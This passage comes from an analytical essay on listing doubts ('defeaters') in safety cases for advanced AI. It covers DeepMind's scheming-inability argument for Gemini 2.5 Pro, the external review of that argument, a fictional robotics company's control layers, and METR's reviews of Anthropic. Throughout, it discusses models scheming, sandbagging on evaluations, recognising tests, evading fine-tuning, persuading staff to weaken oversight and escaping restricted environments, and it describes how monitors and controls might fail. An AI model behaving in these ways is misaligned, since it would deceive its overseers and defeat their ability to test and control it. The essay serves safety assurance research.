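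Bloomfield and Rushby make more progress with the side-claim that a list of hazards is complete. As evidence, they accept that a competent team carefully applied a well-established method of hazard analysis. Although nobody can check whether a list contains every hazard, an assessor can check who made it, what method they used and how long they spent, and would reject the claim if the team had looked for hazards for only an afternoon.

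Indefeasibility therefore restates the problem of unlisted doubts without solving it. No one can know whether a list of doubts is complete, so it is useful to ask instead how thorough the search for them was, which evidence can help to answer. For hazard analysis, that evidence includes a record of how well the methods have worked. The systematic search for defeaters is too new to have such a record, so an assessor who relies on it is mostly trusting the people who carried it out.

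## Defeaters in safety cases for advanced AI, 2021 to 2026

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind listed ten reasons to doubt the argument and left them unresolved. Eleven months later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues added ten more in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They argued that nobody could accept the remaining risk while such doubts were unresolved.

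Safety cases were still new to AI companies. The British government's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026).

### Why doubts appealed to people assuring AI

Engineers had already written defeaters for simpler systems that use machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) prepared template safety arguments for Dstl, the research laboratory of Britain's defence ministry, using an autonomous vehicle as their example. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a system monitor, a sensor that relies on machine learning, and later changes to the system. Each template includes typical defeaters, so engineers have to address the known problems of machine learning in the argument itself. Bloomfield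 and colleagues observed that all safety engineers question their own arguments but often don't write the questions down.

A vehicle's sensor performs a fixed task, and testers can compare its output with what was on the road. The models behind chatbots and coding assistants can attempt almost any task, so good results on a few tasks are much weaker evidence of safety.

Failure data are also scarce. Aircraft engineers can consult decades of incident reports, but AI developers replace their models within months and have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Developers cannot even test for some dangers. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) repeat the point that a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack is by definition poorly understood, so developers cannot check in advance whether a model could carry it out.

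The tests that developers run, called evaluations, can mislead. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools, or because it recognised the test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The last two possibilities are undercutting defeaters.

Developers also judge their own products, and Barrett and colleagues worried that a company's staff would unintentionally choose tasks on which a model was unlikely to show a dangerous ability. They proposed a process resembling a criminal trial, in which the developer's team makes the strongest case it can for safety and challengers try to refute it. The challengers are first members of the team, then people elsewhere in the company, and finally outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that revealed a risk of inadvertent launch.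 Someone involved thought it had helped that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to largely cancel out. But a court has a judge or jury to decide between the two sides, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model. Opposite biases also don't correct a mistake that both sides make.

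### How one open doubt stops an argument

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One branch concerns new kinds of attack. Developers cannot test for these, so the argument relies on noticing such an attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues gave invented confidence figures to the three claims supporting that limit to show how the calculation works.

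| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one more day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Barrett and colleagues also assumed 80% confidence that the three claims together guarantee the seven-day limit. Multiplying all seven figures gives about 17%. A more cautious formula adds up the doubts instead, and it gives zero because they total 150%. To reach 95% for this small fragment, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%, which they thought would be very hard to justify for claims about uncertain future events.

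The inputs are invented, so the 17% does not describe any real developer. Six months later, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either formula for general use.

Two defeaters attack the fragment. New kinds of attack that did not involve AI have gone undetected for many weeks, which casts doubt on one-day detection. Managers under pressure to keep a system online may also ignore the shutdown procedure. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the doubt about detection is enough by itself to stop the whole argument. Until somebody resolves it, the effect spreads upwards:

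1. The claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day is unsupported.
2. The seven-day limit depends on that claim, so it is unsupported too.
3. The claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack depends on the limit and also loses its support.
4. The top claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, depends on all of these and is unsupported.

At that point the 17% is meaningless, and even 97% would be. Claims in other branches, such as the claim that the model would not help attackers with familiar methods, keep their status but cannot restore the top claim. Under this rule, a team with one small question left gets the same result as a team that has barely started.

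Barrett and colleagues therefore proposed an order of work. A team first examines doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, and then those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system. It ranks the rest by a score, which with equal weights is:

priority = (probability that the doubt is true + confidence gained by refuting it) ÷ effort

The doubt about detection has a score of (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38, and the doubt about shutdown has a score of (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85. The team should therefore look into detection first.

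That order is sensible, but the formula adds two quantities of very different size, so the gain in confidence hardly affects the score. A doubt that is certainly true and takes the same effort as the one about detection would score 1.67 and top the list, even if it made no difference to confidence. Multiplying the two quantities would avoid this. Barrett and colleagues recognised that the choice of weights matters a great deal and recommended trying several.

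They also looked for a repeatable way to estimate how likely each doubt was to be true. They had language models act as a panel of experts and ran the exercise ten times on eight doubts from the template. Seven were rated 62% to 73% likely. The eighth, rated 19% likely, was that models might scheme to evade fine-tuning, the further training that testers can use to bring out hidden abilities. The answers varied little from run to run, but consistent answers can still be wrong, and language models may be unreliable judges of how likely language models are to scheme.

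### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's safety case starts from the assumption that the model might be misaligned, meaning that its aims might differ from those its developers intended. Its argument has two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

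Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing about language models and how people deploy and oversee them, and using that knowledge to achieve something. The argument is attractive because the developer does not have to show that the model's aims are good, which is harder.

For the first step, DeepMind compared models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second, it gave the model tasks that required it to act covertly, or to notice and use facts about its own situation, and concluded from the results that the model lacked the necessary skill. According to the reviewers, DeepMind had already noted ten of the doubts on their final list.

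| What the doubts attack | Number | What DeepMind had noted |
|---|---|---|
| The need for exceptional stealth | 3 | A model may have other superhuman skills, such as writing code that people cannot follow; it may act faster than people; it may have more opportunities to do harm |
| The comparison with oversight of employees | 2 | People may check a flood of AI-written code less carefully; commercial pressure may weaken oversight |
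| The evaluations | 5 | The tasks may be too hard or too specific; sandbagging or poor testing may hide abilities; there were few human results for comparison, and they varied widely |

The third row has five entries because its first two doubts apply separately to stealth and to situational awareness. A task that is too hard is a problem because a model might fail it and still be capable of the easier things that real sabotage would require.

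DeepMind called its doubts important but expected the argument to hold in the near future, including for successor models within about four months.

### What the outside reviewers concluded

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. One of them, Bloomfield, had co-invented the method they used. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy. Each first read the safety case alone to avoid influencing the others. They then worked together to describe the system, list routes to harm, check every step of the argument and weigh the evidence. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

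Some of the ten doubts they added concern the wording. The top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument deals only with scheming. Others concern whether a model needs both abilities. A model with little situational awareness could find what it needed in the instructions people gave it, and one without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers also pointed out that DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, but in use it would have software that gave it tools and memory.

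The reviewers' most concrete objection was to the comparison with employees. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything, so the reviewers inferred that a model might not need exceptional stealth to cause such damage.

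The examples are limited evidence. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half a billion dollars. Both events were also accidents. They show that ordinary checks can miss a disastrous change, but a scheming model would have to plan such a change and get it past the same checks.

The reviewers weighed the evaluations as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They judged the results moderately good evidence that the model lacked the abilities on those tasks, and weak evidence that it would lack them in real use. The two people who did this work found that it made them think carefully but that its results were not directly useful.

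The reviewers assumed that DeepMind regarded its own ten doubts as acceptable residual doubts, since it expected the argument to hold. But DeepMind had not estimated the risks or explained why they were tolerable, and Assurance 2.0 requires both. The reviewers concluded that nobody can accept the residual risk of a safety case with unmitigated defeaters.

Poor test results might come from an incapable model or from a capable one that is sandbagging, or hiding its abilities. If nobody has judged how likely sandbagging is, a manager who accepts that doubt does not know how large a risk they are taking. For much the same reason, the reviewers did not try to estimate confidence in the case as a whole.

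DeepMind could answer that it never meant the argument to justify a deployment decision. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had published it only as research. The document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the argument, but DeepMind's safety policy calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. An honest list of open doubts is a strength in a research paper, and the reviewers praised the argument as unusually explicit, but they still judged it by the standards for a deployment decision.

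DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. It has supported outside scrutiny in general, and in December 2025 it called work with independent external experts essential to responsible development (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google also took part in an outside assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes.

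The review cannot show how much the method contributed. The team noticed many of the problems when first reading the safety case, before the structured work began, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more of them. The structured analysis omitted a few significant early doubts, such as the possibility that a model has an ability only partially.

The ten doubts that DeepMind listed also complicate the charge of confirmation bias, because people arguing that their own company's model was safe thought of half the doubts on the final list. As with the fire hazard H73 on the Nimrod, the problem was on record but lacked a good answer.

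The reviewers also tried countercases, which Bloomfield and Rushby had suggested in 2020 but not evaluated. They wrote three, arguing that DeepMind relied too heavily on evaluations, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about how the company had built and managed it. They did not argue in any of the three that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm, so these are weaker than countercases in the original sense, which are arguments for the opposite of the top claim, and work more like long defeaters.

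### Doubts raised too late to change the design

Feakins and colleagues had made a similar complaint about product evidence in March 2026, arguing that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written theirs at the end, to show that a finished model does not display dangerous abilities. Feakins and colleagues wrote that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash cannot replace those decisions.

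A list of defeaters is more useful early in development. Engineers who raise a doubt during design can change the design. Once the model is finished, they can still test it again, restrict its use or retrain it at some cost, but they will be tempted to explain the doubt away. Kelly calls a safety case produced this way "apologetic", and Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers could repeat the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave condemned.

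They found faults in the arguments too. In the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues used, evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The template doesn't explain why that evidence is enough, so a reviewer has no reasoning to challenge at that step.

Feakins and colleagues also objected, less convincingly, to some AI researchers' suggestion that regulators review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. They replied that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's defence ministry had rejected them. This history does not show that risk cases are a bad idea for AI, where they would serve much the same purpose as a countercase. AI developers may also ask for evidence that established practice makes systems safer, and Habli, one of the three, had acknowledged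 in earlier work that there is little.

### A company that borrows the argument

In August 2026 some of the same people tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work among people and wants Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. RobotCorp's top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. A single death or a loss of more than $10 million counts as unacceptable.

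DeepMind's argument was a poor fit because it concerned much greater harm. It also assumed that DeepMind's own staff would oversee the model, but a customer who buys the model does not get those overseers. The RobotCorp team therefore added checks on the model's code and physical limits on the robots as two layers of protection, and listed the defeaters of the combined argument.

| Part of the argument | Defeaters | Unresolved | Example |
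|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on the model | 4 | 3 | The model may act faster than overseers can respond |
| DeepMind's claim that the model lacks the abilities | 11 | 11 | A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour |
| The argument as a whole | 3 | 3 | Using the model may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee |
| All | 18 | 17 | |

The team closed one defeater, a doubt about whether oversight works as well on AI as on people. They closed it by withdrawing the assumption that it does and designing stricter controls. A Baconian record of 1|18 would suggest that the team had refuted the doubt, when they had accepted it and changed the argument.

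The open doubts were still useful. During the work, the team changed the question for RobotCorp's managers from whether to deploy the model to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. It also planned to drop DeepMind's argument from future versions. The team expects that arguments from inability will stop working for the most capable models anyway, citing the stealth and situational awareness of an OpenAI agent in a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. But RobotCorp is fictional, so nobody had to bear the cost of a delay or justify the delay to a competitor's customers.

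### A verdict despite open doubts

METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about its models. METR does not call its method eliminative, but the material is comparable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, including that the company's analysis of threats is sufficient. Its limitations section lists possibilities that would serve as defeaters, such as that models have stronger covert abilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes.

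In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models had limited abilities. But they thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

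Someone applying Assurance 2.0 strictly would have stopped at the open doubts and marked the top claim "unsupported". Jurkovic and colleagues instead judged separately whether the conclusion is probably true and whether the argument justifies believing it. Their answer is more useful to managers who must decide now, because they can't tell from "unsupported" whether the danger is slight or serious. But a busy reader may remember only that the reviewers agreed.

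METR's other reviews benefited from closer contact with the developer. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. DeepMind's reviewers had no such access and spent part of their time working out things the developer could have told them, such as what the system consisted of.

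### Can anyone list the doubts about a model they do not understand?

Engineers know how a fuel coupling works and roughly how it can fail. AI developers train a model without designing its abilities one by one, and they cannot reliably predict its behavior from its inner workings. Any list of doubts may be incomplete, but a list of doubts about an AI model depends even more on what people happen to imagine.

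DeepMind noted ten doubts about its own argument, and the reviewers added ten more. The RobotCorp team then found others, for example that a model might get past restrictions by trying every setting, without understanding its situation. When the team compared its own safety case with official British guidance on human insiders, it found that it had left out some routes to harm, including a model's influence over employees. Each group had seen the earlier lists, so the searches were not independent, but there is no sign that new doubts were becoming harder to find.

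Researchers could estimate the total number of doubts by having two groups list them separately. If each group found 20 doubts and 16 were the same, a standard method that ecologists use to count animals would put the total at about 25. If only four were the same, the estimate would be 100. The estimate would be too low if some doubts were hard for everybody to think of, which is likely with a poorly understood model, but even a low estimate would show whether a list was clearly unfinished.

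Sandbagging is a different kind of problem because it affects the evidence meant to eliminate other doubts. The reviewers objected to DeepMind's argument on the grounds that an assessor can trust tests that seem to show a model cannot scheme only by assuming that it is not scheming during them. A count of doubts would include sandbagging once, or twice if it appeared in both branches, even though it undermines every test of the model's behaviour. Running more tests of the same sort cannot remove this doubt. The reviewers suggested other evidence, such as examining the model's internal states or using techniques designed to bring out hidden abilities.

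Barrett and colleagues encountered a related difficulty in the cyberattack example. If a doubt about the monitoring remains, developers have to estimate the harm from attacks they cannot yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggested arguing that society or the system could withstand such an attack, but had not developed that argument.

The RobotCorp team takes the more promising approach of listing the ways the controls on the model could fail, instead of everything the model might do. The team assumes an adversary that writes code as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread a harmful change over any number of submissions, but cannot alter the environment in which the checks run. RobotCorp can then plant harmful changes and measure how many the checks catch. If harmful code still gets through, physical limits on the robot hold whatever the software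 does. Most of the remaining doubts concern checks and machinery, which engineers understand much better than they understand the model.

This works best for machines that can be physically limited. A general-purpose model that writes software for banks or advises officials has no equivalent of a hard stop on a robot's arm. The assumption that the model cannot alter the checks also may not hold. The RobotCorp team accepts that AI agents may break out of restricted environments, and that a model working inside a company could influence the safety case itself. Anthropic's risk report already has a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment.

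Some of the dangers people list do occur. The DeepMind reviewers had described a test environment mistakenly left open to the internet, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed four cases in which models in such an environment gained access to outsiders' real systems. The cause was a configuration error of a kind security engineers know well, so foreseeing it is some evidence that a list can cover familiar failures, but little evidence that it can cover unfamiliar ones.

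The RobotCorp team suggests that knowing an advanced model is not understood may itself be useful. A decision-maker who learns that nobody can list the important doubts about a model has a reason to restrict it or wait. A developer would still have to decide how little understanding is too little, and it would be judging its own product.
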